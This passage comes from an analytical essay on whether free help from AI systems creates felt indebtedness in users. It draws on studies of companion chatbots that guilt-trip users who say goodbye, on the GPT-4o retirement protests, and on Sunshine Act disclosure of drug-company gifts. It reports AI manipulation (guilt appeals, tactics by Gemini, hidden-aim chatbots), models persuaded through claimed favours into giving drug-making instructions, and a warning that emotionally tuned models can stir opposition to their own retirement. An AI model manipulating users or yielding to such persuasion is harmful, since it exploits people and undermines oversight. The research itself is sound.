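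Five of the six apps used emotional pressure in response to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes (37.4%), with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing service called Flourish, never did. About a fifth of the manipulative replies (8% of all goodbyes on the five apps) suggested that leaving would hurt the companion. Another third complained that the user was leaving too soon, which might also make people feel guilty.

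To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes. The participants then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
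|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hinted that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretended to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complained that it hadn't got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protested that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claimed to exist only for the user and begged them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

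All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite goodbye, but the begging one, the most obvious appeal to guilt, had the smallest effect. Participants also rated how guilty, curious, angry and entertained they felt. Guilt did not explain the extra time or messages in any group. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint, and anger led people to send more messages, often to object.

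Guilt about a chatbot's feelings is different from felt indebtedness. People can feel bad about leaving a needy stranger who has never helped them, and none of the five replies mentioned anything the companion had done for the user. An appeal to debt, which De Freitas and colleagues did not test, would have reminded the user of past help, such as nights when the companion had listened to their worries. All six groups had also talked with the companion for 15 minutes before the replies differed, so any felt debt for the conversation should have been about equal across groups.

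Politeness influenced users more clearly than guilt did. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply from a companion chatbot. About 43% of these people answered politely, and three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Even among those the chatbot had begged to stay, 54% were polite, and one person kept reassuring the chatbot. If people follow the rules of polite conversation with a machine, they may follow the norm of reciprocity too, but sending a courteous last message is a much smaller step than paying for a subscription.

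Begging may also drive users away. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they were to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average was 70 after the begging reply and 46 after a neutral one. The hint that the companion had more to say kept people in the live chats longest and did not significantly raise the ratings, so a company that wanted to keep users' attention would have little reason to use guilt instead.

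These were short conversations with an unfamiliar companion, and people may need a closer relationship before they feel guilty. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, but they did not test the begging reply at different conversation lengths.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when some users had been talking to it for more than a year. The company restored it within days, after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Defending the model would have been an obvious way to reciprocate, so the protests might be evidence of gratitude or loyalty.

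Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 13% described practical dependence on it. Some of the posts sound grateful. One user wrote that the model "saved me from anxiety and depression", and another thanked OpenAI for bringing it back. But the first user also called the model "my everything", and others wrote about grief, the loss of a friend or damage to their business. No user whom Lai quotes argues that users owe the model something for its help.

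Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied a much larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to classify the reasons that users gave. Of the 22,879 posts with an explicit reason:

- 37% appealed to trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship.
- 31% preferred the model's style or the quality of its answers.
- 29% argued that removing it was unfair or violated users' rights.
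- 28% complained that no other model was an adequate replacement.
- 25% appealed to wider social or ethical values.
- 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history of work.

A post could fall into two of Wu's six categories at once. None was specifically for gratitude or debt, and only 1.6% of the posts gave a reason that didn't fit any of the six. Wu developed the categories partly by reading the posts, so a frequent argument from debt would probably have stood out. Some grateful posts may still have been classified under trust and relationships, and the checks on the classification were preliminary.

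Attachment explains the mourning better than gratitude does. One user in Lai's sample wrote that they were in "full grief mode", which gratitude alone would not lead someone to write. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) supports this reading and treats the protests as grief rather than as a rational judgement that users had lost a more capable model. That seems too narrow for the whole movement, because many posts in Wu's data complained about inadequate replacements or unfair treatment. A person whose work depended on GPT-4o could reasonably want it back without being attached to it.

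Most of the protesters, like Blau's neighbours, stood to benefit if the help continued. A campaign for the model by people who had no wish to use it again would be better evidence of gratitude. About 12% of the posts with a specific demand were about rights and welfare, but Wu's category covers the rights of users, other humans and AI, so it can't show how many people were acting for the model's sake.

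Attachment may also vary between countries. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found language of attachment in 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English posts from the first 48 hours. In the trust game, Japanese players also felt guiltier than Americans about exploiting an AI. The two results may have a common cause, but people who post about losing a model are not a random sample of either country. Even the posts Wu collected over eight months came from only 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each.

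Much of the goodwill GPT-4o had earned did not extend to OpenAI. The most common theme in Wu's data was the company's handling of the dispute and whether users could still trust it. Malmendier and Schmidt's model would predict resentment here, although customers who lose a product they like may be angry even without a norm of reciprocity. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. In this case users opposed the model's maker, but a company could try to turn the same loyalty against a regulator that wanted to withdraw a model.

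### Favours that influence a model

People also do favours for chatbots, or claim to. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes a model more compliant. In one version of the experiment, the user told GPT-4o mini that they had spent all their time researching possible answers for it, then asked it to insult them in return. The model complied 23% of the time, compared with 12% when the user claimed to have spent only a little time.

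The user claimed to have helped in both versions, so the difference between them shows the effect of a bigger effort, not the effect of a favour compared with no favour. In Munich, doubling the giver's sacrifice did not make people more loyal.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models for instructions for making regulated drugs in a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. In the test of reciprocity, the user first gave the model notes about a related substance. The models complied 31% of the time when the user claimed to have written the notes by hand and 24% when the user claimed to have photographed them. The difference was one of the smallest effects among the seven persuasion techniques tested, though Meincke and colleagues warn that effect sizes depend heavily on the wording.

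They suggest that models learn such responses from human writing, in which people often return favours, and from training that rewards polite and cooperative answers. The results therefore suggest that models have picked up the pattern of reciprocity. The results are not evidence that users return a model's favours, because here the user did the favour and the model complied.

### Other reasons why free offers work

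A free offer can lead to a sale even if no user feels indebted. Suppose a school's teachers use a free assistant for two years and the school then buys it. The teachers have stored their lesson plans in it and would need time to learn another. It may also be the best product available. Some teachers might feel ungrateful switching after so much free help, but the purchase alone would not show whether any of them did.

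The same problem affects the finding that 90% of OpenEvidence's users return from one month to the next. They may find the answers good or be used to the service, and once a hospital has built it into its patient records, switching takes work. Comparing heavy users with light ones would not isolate felt indebtedness either, because heavy users have received more help but also have more experience with the product and more to lose by leaving.

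Chatbots have no equivalent of Open Payments. They help users in many small ways that nobody has priced, and the deployer usually holds the only full record of who received help, what the product asked for afterwards and whether the user agreed.

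## How an obligation effect could be detected

Asking users whether they repay an AI system's favours would be the simplest test, but it would provide weak evidence. Users, like doctors who accept lunches from drug companies, could easily miss a small effect on their own decisions.

People may also keep quiet about a favour they did notice. In the robot bribery experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, some players wrote about the robot's odd behaviour, but only three mentioned it when a researcher interviewed them, and those three described it as a malfunction. In their feedback, no player linked the extra money to the robot's later request for help. Sandoval and colleagues suspect that some players said nothing because they wanted to keep the money.

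### What questionnaires can add

Psychologists measure indebtedness both as a lasting tendency and as a feeling about one particular favour. They mostly measure the tendency with the Revised Indebtedness Scale, 22 statements that people agree or disagree with. Bernabé-Valero, Moret-Tatay and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Properties of the Indebtedness Scale (IS-R) in Spanish University Students*, found that the statements fall into four groups: dislike of material debts, discomfort at receiving help, strict personal standards for repaying it, and unease about gifts. The students answered consistently (0.92 on a measure of reliability that runs up to 1). Those with higher indebtedness scores tended to be slightly less grateful in general, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.20. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability and validity of the revised indebtedness scale in Chinese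 university students*, tested a Chinese version on 1,057 people.

Scores on this scale could help in an experiment, because an obligation effect should be larger among people who feel indebted easily. A score can't show that someone feels indebted to a particular assistant.

Researchers measure the feeling itself by asking people to think of a favour and rate words such as "grateful", "thankful", "indebted" and "obligated" from 1 to 7. Separate ratings are useful because gratitude and indebtedness respond to different things. In *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, Chan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had 759 American students recall a favour and read about an imaginary one. The helper's motive was kind in some versions and selfish in others. This motive accounted for 33% of the variation in gratitude in the recalled favours and 16% in the imaginary ones,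 but for no more than 1% of the variation in indebtedness in either. Students who thought the helper expected something back felt slightly more indebted and less grateful.

Researchers could use this difference to study AI by telling half of an assistant's users that the help is free because the company hopes to sell them something later. Gratitude should then fall while indebtedness stays about the same. If compliance also stayed about the same, indebtedness would explain it better than gratitude. If compliance fell, the cause could be either lower gratitude or lower trust in the company.

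Gao and colleagues estimated people's motives from what they did with their money as well as from ratings. In their game, helpers could pay to spare participants pain, and participants could then give the helper some money in return. Participants heard that some helpers knew they might be repaid and that others thought repayment was impossible. They believed that the helpers who knew expected more back and cared less about them. From the amounts participants returned, Gao and colleagues estimated how much each participant weighed their own money, concern for the helper and obligation. A similar experiment with an assistant could tell some users that, when the company provided the help, it had no plans to ask them for anything.

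People who feel grateful or indebted often feel both, so using ratings to attribute compliance to one emotion depends on people telling the two apart. *Does Felt Obligation or Gratitude Better Explain the Relationship* reports three field studies in which gratitude explained employees' response to a supportive employer better than felt obligation did. That result might not hold everywhere, since Bernabé-Valero and colleagues cite research in which gratitude made Korean students, but not American students, feel indebted.

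Asking users about gratitude can also make them feel indebted. *The proximal experience of gratitude* reports three studies in which people who recalled something they were grateful for felt more indebted than people who did a comparison exercise. If researchers ask users how grateful they are before making a request, they may create the indebtedness they want to measure. If they ask after the request, users who agreed to it may feel they have already repaid the AI. One solution is to ask a random half of the users before the request and check whether they comply more often than the rest.

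### Two assistants and four groups

The best test of an obligation effect is an experiment that varies whether an assistant helps and which assistant then makes a request. Fogg and Nass used this design in 1997, and researchers could repeat it with chatbots. Each participant would bring a task to an assistant. The assistant would do the task well for half the participants and fail at it for the other half. A request would then come either from that assistant or from an identical one the participant had not used.

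The percentages below are invented, and show how many people in each group agree to the request.

| | Same assistant asks | Identical assistant asks |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant helped | 34% | 26% |
| First assistant did not help | 18% | 24% |

The full comparison, which statisticians call the interaction, is

$$(34 - 26) - (18 - 24) = 8 + 6 = 14 \text{ points}$$

Of these 14 points, 8 are reward, because people who got help agree more often when the helper asks. The other 6 are retaliation, because people whose assistant failed agree less often when that same assistant asks. Reporting all 14 points as repayment for help would overstate the repayment effect by three quarters. Without the second assistant, the only available comparison would be 34% against 18%, a 16-point gap that also includes the 2 points by which help made people more agreeable to any assistant.

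The split between 8 and 6 is accurate only if people don't prefer an assistant simply because it is familiar. If familiarity added 3 points to both groups in the left-hand column, the true reward would be 5 points and the true retaliation 9, though the total would still be 14. To measure familiarity, researchers could add two groups who chat with the first assistant without asking it for anything.

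Such an experiment needs many people. To compare two groups that agree at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed in each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. To detect a difference between 34% and 26%, the formula gives about 510 people per group, or more than 2,000 in all, while Fogg and Nass had 76. Detecting the 6-point difference in retaliation would take about 720 people per group. If an assistant's help raised compliance by only 4%, as drug company payments raised prescribing, 26% would become about 27%, and each group would need around 28,000 people.

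To stop participants from treating two copies of a chatbot as one helper, researchers should give the second assistant its own name and appearance, and ask participants afterwards whether they thought the two were separate. Even then, participants may feel indebted to the company and repay either of its assistants, so comparing responses to the two would not detect the effect. Adding a request from another company's assistant would reveal it.

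A test could also make the request in the assistant's voice for some users and in the company's name for others. Belmi and Pfeffer found in a series of experiments that people feel less obliged to return favours in an organisational setting than in a personal one, partly because they doubt the helper's motives. A company might therefore get more in return by having a friendly assistant make the request.

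### Separating debt from trust and liking

The request should benefit only the asker and have nothing to do with the asker's skill, so that justified trust in the assistant's competence can't explain why users agree to it. A dull marketing survey would work well, but a subscription would not, since good help is a reason to buy one.

Liking is harder to remove, because people tend to like those who help them. But repaying the helper should end a feeling of debt without ending the liking. Researchers could ask some of the people who got help to spend five minutes labelling pictures for the assistant that helped them, and ask others to do the same work for a different assistant. The helper would then ask both groups to fill in the survey. The groups would be equally tired and equally used to saying yes, but only the first would have repaid the helper. In the invented example, an effect due entirely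 to debt should shrink from 8 points to about zero in the first group. If it stayed at 8, liking or lasting gratitude would be a better explanation.

An experiment with students suggests a problem with making the helper unpleasant, which might seem an easier way to remove liking. In *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance* (Shaw, 2008), a confederate stopped shelving books to show each student the way to a room, and then asked for help with the books. The confederate either said the break was welcome, to lower the student's sense of obligation, or complained of getting no work done all day because of people who needed directions, to raise it. The confederate then bumped into somebody and either apologised or swore at them, to seem more or less likeable.

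Shaw concluded that obligation does not make people comply if they dislike the person who did the favour. If so, users would not return a favour from an unpleasant assistant even if indebtedness were the real cause of compliance, and researchers would wrongly attribute the effect to liking. The evidence is weak because Shaw's first two experiments had only 20 students per group, and some students laughed at the swearing.

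Researchers should also vary the delay between the help and the request, for example by making the request immediately, a day later or a week later. Both the helper and the other assistant need to make requests at each delay, since people may be less willing to do a survey on a different day, whoever asks. An obligation effect should fade faster than users' opinion of the assistant's competence, which researchers can measure separately. Gratitude may fade about as fast as felt debt, so varying the delay can't distinguish the two.

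### What deployers' records could show

Chuan, Kessler and Milkman (2018), in *Field study of charitable giving reveals that reciprocity decays over time*, measured this fading outside the laboratory. An American hospital system mailed donation requests to recent patients in batches, so two patients whose first visits were up to 60 days apart could get the letter on the same date. The patients could not have known when the letters would go out, so the wait between visit and letter was close to random.

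Among 18,515 patients, an extra 30 days of waiting reduced the chance of a donation by about 30%. That decline is much slower than in the experiment by Burger and colleagues, where a small favour's effect was gone within a week. Medical care is a far bigger benefit than a soft drink, and saving a baker's weekend falls in between. The patients opened the letters at home, so they were under little social pressure. Chuan and colleagues could not separate debt from gratitude, though, and the patients may simply have thought about the hospital less as time passed.

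A company that emails all its users on the same day could do the same analysis with the time since each user's last big task. It could learn more by giving out benefits at random. For example, it could give extra credits to some of the users who reach their limit, and a week later ask everyone who reached it to fill in a survey for its marketing department. It could then link the record of credits to the record of answers, much as researchers link drug company payments to prescriptions, although those payments aren't assigned at random.

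Extra credits also give people more time with the product, which may make them like it more or use it out of habit. A third group should therefore get the same credits with a message that their plan includes them. This group could use the product as much as the gift group but would not think it had received a gift. If the gift group answered the survey more often, the difference would come from the gift itself, through either debt or gratitude. A service with hundreds of thousands of users could detect an effect of one percentage point.

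To look for harm to third parties, researchers would need to link these records to decisions made elsewhere. For a free assistant for American doctors, they could match its logs to Medicare's prescribing data using the doctors' national identification numbers. They could check whether doctors randomly given an extra benefit prescribed more of the advertised drugs. The logs would have to include the ads each doctor saw, because a doctor who uses the assistant more will also see more ads.

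The deployer holds nearly all of this information, apart from those outside decisions. If it tests its upgrade offers, it may already have evidence of an obligation effect without having looked for one.

Outsiders mostly get such records when a company chooses to share them. Chuan and colleagues used data that the hospital system had selected for them, and OpenEvidence employees helped write the JAMA study of the company's service. Users of ChatGPT and some other services can export their conversations and give them to researchers, but these files don't show which users were randomly assigned a benefit or what users clicked outside the chat. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks. This access covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service as a very large platform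 or search engine.

### Audits of what models write

Outsiders can study a model's output without the deployer's permission. In an audit, researchers or a second model play the user and then classify the replies. To find appeals to debt, they would look for reminders of past help, claims of effort or sacrifice, and hints that the user is ungrateful. The script would need to include real help, a request from the assistant and a refusal by the user, because a model may not mention what it has done until the user refuses.

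A true reminder of past help can still put pressure on the user. *Gratitude Intervention Evokes Indebtedness* describes an experiment in which people who wrote about their gratitude to someone important felt more indebted than a control group. An assistant that lists everything it did on the baker's invoices just before making a request might have a similar effect, although it may matter much less to the baker than a friend or parent does. Claims of sacrifice are easier to judge, since a chatbot that says it gave up its evening is making a false statement.

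Some existing tests cover guilt, but hardly any cover returned favours. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users, often for profit. None of its six categories is about guilt or reciprocity. The closest are user retention, where a chatbot tries to seem like a friend, which appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations, and brand bias, where it favours its maker's products, which appeared in 29%. However, the prompts were designed to provoke these behaviours, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The paper mentions that models built to sell subscriptions might use "confirmshaming", wording a choice so that people feel ashamed to refuse, but it did not test for this. Each test was a single prompt and reply, so the model had no earlier favour to mention.

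*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) includes "guilt tripping", defined as making people feel guilty for not complying. Its conversations are simulated by language models, so they can show whether a model uses the tactic but not whether the tactic works on people.

Google DeepMind has tested both. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In most groups, the company's Gemini 3 Pro model argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. Participants could then act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. In the policy conversations, another model looked for eight manipulative tactics, which included appeals to guilt but not reciprocity.

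When the researchers told Gemini to use such tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only the goal, 8.8% did. Appeals to guilt were among the three most common tactics in both cases. People were no more likely to change their views on policy when Gemini was told to manipulate them. Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. This doesn't prove that guilt backfires, because the model may have used it when people were already resisting.

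Guilt does increase compliance between people. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (Boster, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) combined 47 results and found an average correlation of 0.26 between the two. This is compatible with the DeepMind finding because those experiments made people feel guilty, whereas the DeepMind researchers counted attempts to induce guilt, which can fail or annoy people.

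In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between tactics and effects. They had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. In some groups, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it or getting them to spend money. Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models' direct predictions of this change did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5.

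An audit can therefore show that a model appeals to guilt or debt, but not that users give in. It can also miss an obligation effect entirely, because users can feel indebted without being told that they owe anything. The offer under the baker's tax form might read only "Upgrade now", and if it came from the app rather than the model, a test that sends prompts to the model would never trigger it. Auditors who used the finished product as customers would see the offer and could record whether such requests tend to follow completed tasks. To find out whether the help made the baker more likely to accept, they would still need an experiment that varies the offer's timing or sender.

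## What disclosure of gifts achieved in medicine

Drug companies once held the only full record of what they gave doctors, much as deployers now hold the records of what chatbots do for users. American law now requires disclosure of these gifts, in the hope that publicity will protect patients. It could do so in four ways. Doctors and companies might drop payments they would be embarrassed to see online. Patients might question the advice of doctors who took company money. Doctors who had to declare a gift might advise patients more carefully. Researchers and prosecutors might use the records to find abuses.

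### What companies must report

Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. *Sunshine Act Effects on Physicians* (Agrawal, Brennan and Budetti, 2014) traces public interest in disclosure to the extent of doctors' ties with industry. In a 2007 study, 94% of American doctors had some relationship with industry and 83% had received gifts.

The act covers makers of drugs, medical devices and supplies, as well as organisations that buy these products for groups of hospitals. They tell the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, what they give, and CMS publishes the reports in Open Payments by the end of each June. At first the act covered payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. Since 2021 it has also covered payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and members of a few similar professions,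 but it still exempts those to trainee doctors. Recipients have 45 days before publication to check the entries about them and dispute any errors.

Companies don't have to report some small gifts. The 2026 threshold for a single item is $13.82, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. Companies must report cheaper items only if everything they give one recipient in a year totals more than $138.13. A company could therefore give a doctor ten $13 sandwiches in a year without any of them appearing in the database.

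CMS's *Data Overview* puts the total disclosed for 2025 at $14.67 billion, in 17.07 million records from 1,833 companies. Most was research funding ($9.50 billion), and another $1.25 billion was ownership stakes in the companies held by doctors and their families. The remaining $3.92 billion includes the meals, gifts, travel and fees that industry critics worry about most. The records cover 667,898 doctors, 362,261 other clinicians and 1,327 teaching hospitals.

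The act does not ban any payment, and CMS tells readers that an entry is not meant to suggest anything improper. Enforcement is light. In the year to September 2025, CMS contacted 1,211 companies about their reporting and sent nine warning letters but imposed no fines, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026).

Most European countries leave disclosure to the drug industry. Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, explains that national industry associations run most of the databases and that many let doctors opt out of being named. In Britain, companies name the individual recipient for only about 55% of the value they transfer. France and Portugal instead require disclosure by law.

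### Effects on prescribing

Several American states passed disclosure laws before the federal government did, so researchers could compare doctors newly subject to such a law with similar doctors who were not. They measured how much prescribing changed in each group and treated the difference between the changes as the law's effect.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2012) studied laws that Maine and West Virginia had passed in 2004. According to Medical Economics, they expected doctors deterred from accepting payments to prescribe fewer branded statins and antidepressants, because each class contains many similar drugs and marketing strongly affects the choice. Two other teams studied a Massachusetts law that took effect in July 2009. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, used insurance claims from counties along the state's borders. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating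 Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, followed 5,730 doctors in five states for four years.

*Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares Massachusetts and Vermont with neighboring states. Massachusetts and Vermont already had disclosure laws, so the federal act should have changed less there. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the act's 2021 extension to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, using doctors as the comparison group.

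| Law | Change in prescribing | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Maine and West Virginia, 2004 | Very little switching to generics, not significant | Pham-Kanter and colleagues |
| Massachusetts, 2009 | Branded statins down 46–54%, antidepressants 50–56%, antipsychotics 31–32% | Guo and colleagues |
| Massachusetts, 2009 | Brand-name drugs down about 4% | Chao and Larkin |
| Federal act, 2013 | New prescriptions for branded statins down 7% | Li and colleagues |
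| Federal extension, 2021 | Generics' share of prescriptions up 0.23 percentage points | Nadeem and colleagues |

The percentages for Guo and colleagues come from Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020) and are too large for disclosure alone to explain. Even if payments raise statin prescribing by 73%, the early estimate by Grennan and colleagues, removing every payment would lower it by only $1 - 1/1.73$, or about 42%. Guo and colleagues found a larger drop for branded statins, even though many companies kept paying doctors after the law.

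Something besides disclosure probably contributed to the drop. The same Massachusetts law also restricted some gifts and meals, so a ban may have caused part of it. Prescriptions for generics also fell, though by less. Any unrelated change that reduced prescribing in Massachusetts but not in neighbouring states would produce the same pattern.

Chao and Larkin's estimate that prescriptions fell by about 4% is more believable. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, a summary of their research, puts the drop at 135,000 prescriptions over two years. Doctors did not replace these with generics. Chao and Larkin suggest that companies' meals and payments may have led doctors to prescribe drugs to patients who would otherwise have received none, or who could have bought a remedy over the counter.

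They also found that new drugs were less affected than older ones. If company visits influenced doctors mainly by informing them, doctors who stopped accepting meals should have cut back most on new drugs, which they knew least about. The result fits reciprocity better, although a representative can also persuade a doctor to prescribe a familiar drug more often.

The doctors who accepted the most from companies after the disclosure law did not change their prescribing. This is weaker evidence than it seems that publicity does not affect heavy recipients. Any heavy recipient who responded to the law by refusing payments would have left that group, so it consisted largely of doctors the law had not deterred.

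The federal act had a small effect in absolute terms. Doctors in the counties newly subject to disclosure each wrote only about 0.4 new prescriptions a month for branded statins, so a 7% drop means roughly one fewer per doctor every three years. The drop was 15% among the third of doctors whose prescriptions had cost the most before the act. The comparison with Massachusetts and Vermont is also a problem, because doctors in the newly covered counties prescribed about four times as many branded statins, so their prescribing could fall further as use of these drugs declined in both groups. Li and colleagues checked that the two groups had followed parallel trends before the act, but they had only eleven months of earlier data.

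Nadeem and colleagues had records on more than 1.2 million clinicians and found that the generic share of prescriptions by nurse practitioners and physician assistants rose by only 0.23 percentage points. That share was already 85%, which left little room for improvement. The rise is equivalent to cutting their brand-name prescriptions by about 1.5%, which Nadeem and colleagues consider too small to matter clinically.

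### Effects on payments

If disclosure reduces prescribing by making doctors refuse gifts, it should also reduce payments. It seems to have reduced mainly the smallest ones.

*Mandatory Disclosure* (Chen, Levonyan and colleagues, 2019) compares states that published drug companies' payments, states that collected reports of them but kept the reports confidential, and states with no disclosure law. Payment data rarely exist in places without disclosure laws, but between 2009 and 2011 twelve drug companies published their payments in all fifty states, which made the comparison possible. Ten of the companies did so because of legal action.

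In the states that published payments, doctors who accepted less than $100 in total received less than similar doctors elsewhere, and those who accepted more than $100 received more. Payments in states that kept the reports confidential looked the same as payments in states with no reporting law. Companies had to do the paperwork whether or not the reports were published, so the paperwork can't explain the difference. The more likely reason is that some doctors did not want the public to see that they had accepted a free lunch.

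Chen and colleagues explain the rise at the top in a similar way. If publicity makes doctors more reluctant, a company has to pay more to persuade each one, which is worthwhile only for doctors who can influence many sales. Payments for meals and speaking fell, while payments for consulting rose. Companies choose the label, so they may have relabeled some speaking fees as consulting fees. Only three states published payments, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

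Studies of the federal act point in the same direction:

- Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, studied four large companies. In states that were new to disclosure, the number of doctors accepting meals fell by almost 900 a year per state, relative to Massachusetts or Minnesota. Travel payments did not change significantly. Each comparison used only 16 data points, so the exact numbers are unreliable.
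- Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, followed payments to 50,000 doctors from the makers of 16 diabetes drugs. Putting the data online had no significant effect on the average monthly payment. Payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily.
- Lexchin cites research in which the share of doctors receiving payments fell in every specialty between 2014 and 2018. Doctors who received less than $50,000 a year got less than before, but those above that level got as much or more.

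Gifts to doctors are still common. Cheng and colleagues counted 624,730 doctors who received payments in 2014, and CMS's figure for 2025 is about 7% higher. The profession has also grown, so the share of doctors who accept something may have fallen.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether the reports were public. Maine and West Virginia kept theirs confidential, so patients and colleagues could not see what a doctor had accepted. Pham-Kanter and colleagues were therefore testing whether doctors change their behaviour when only a state office knows about their payments, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that they don't.

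Doctors seem to have acted on the prospect of exposure, before any payments were made public. Chao and Larkin detected a fall in prescribing before Massachusetts published anything, and Li and colleagues found the sharpest fall after companies had started recording payments but before the data went online. Guo and colleagues' 2021 study measured changes from the date of publication, so its baseline would already have included any doctor who had given up free meals a year earlier. Its result therefore doesn't show that the law as a whole had no effect on payments.

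Public disclosure probably lowers brand-name prescribing by a few per cent, mostly because some doctors stop accepting small gifts. Felt indebtedness is the most plausible explanation for how these gifts influence prescribing. Lexchin writes that there is no evidence that Open Payments has changed how doctors prescribe, which is too strong given the results from Li and colleagues, although their study covers one class of drugs in a few counties over two and a half years of reporting.

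### What patients did with the information

CMS says that Open Payments gives patients information to help them make health care decisions, but few patients have used it. In a national survey, Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2017) found that about two thirds of the patients they could match to a doctor had seen one who had accepted industry payments in the past year. Only 12% of respondents knew that the payment data were public, and only 5% knew whether their own doctor had received any payments. *Evaluating Open Payments*, an article in JAMA, adds that patients who did look would struggle to interpret what they found. They might even take a payment as a sign that their doctor is a leading expert, just as shoppers sometimes take a high price as a sign of quality.

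Fadlallah, Nas and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge, Beliefs and Attitudes of Patients and the General Public*, reviewed 20 studies and found that people generally supported disclosure, but mostly wanted it as an easy-to-read document or a conversation with their doctor. A searchable database with 17 million new records a year does not meet either preference.

Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, tested the effect of telling patients directly about their doctors' payments from industry. The study included 1,903 patients with appointments at a large American hospital, whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Randomly chosen patients received a letter about these payments. The letters made patients better informed but did not significantly change their trust in the doctor or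 the hospital. It made no difference whether the letter emphasised the risks or the benefits of such payments.

This experiment is the best evidence on whether patients act on disclosure, because it randomized who got a letter. It suggests that better publicity for the database would not be enough. Patients may have thought the payments were harmless, or they may have worried but been unable to tell whether the payments affected their own treatment. A patient who learns that an adviser has a conflict of interest still doesn't know how much to adjust for it, or in which direction. The doctors in this experiment were well-paid consultants, whom patients may have seen as experts, so the result might not apply to doctors who accept only free lunches.

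Disclosure may still have reduced trust in doctors in general. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) surveyed the same Americans before and after Open Payments went online, and compared states where payments had just become public with states that had already published them. Trust in people's own doctors and in the profession fell in the newly covered states relative to the others. Since hardly anyone looks up their doctor, news coverage is a more likely cause than the records. A general fall in trust is a poor outcome because it also affects doctors who accept nothing.

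Patients may learn more about drug marketing from what they see at the doctor's office than from a disclosure database. Makowska, Ozaki and Ozieranski (2026) surveyed 1,057 Poles for *Pharmaceutical marketing and patient trust* and found that 83.4% had noticed some sign of marketing aimed at doctors. Respondents trusted doctors slightly less if they had seen a company logo in a doctor's office, met a company representative or waited longer because of one. However, people who already distrust doctors may be quicker to notice a logo.

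Poles who had received a free drug sample trusted doctors slightly more. If patients respond to gifts as doctors do, they could feel goodwill toward a doctor who gives them a company's sample, though they might also reasonably appreciate a doctor who saves them money.

### When an adviser declares a conflict in person

Open Payments doesn't require the doctor to say anything. In lectures, journal articles and some consultations, advisers declare their own interests, and experiments suggest that doing so can make their advice worse.

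In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who could examine it closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators were told about this conflict of interest for half of the advisers who had it.

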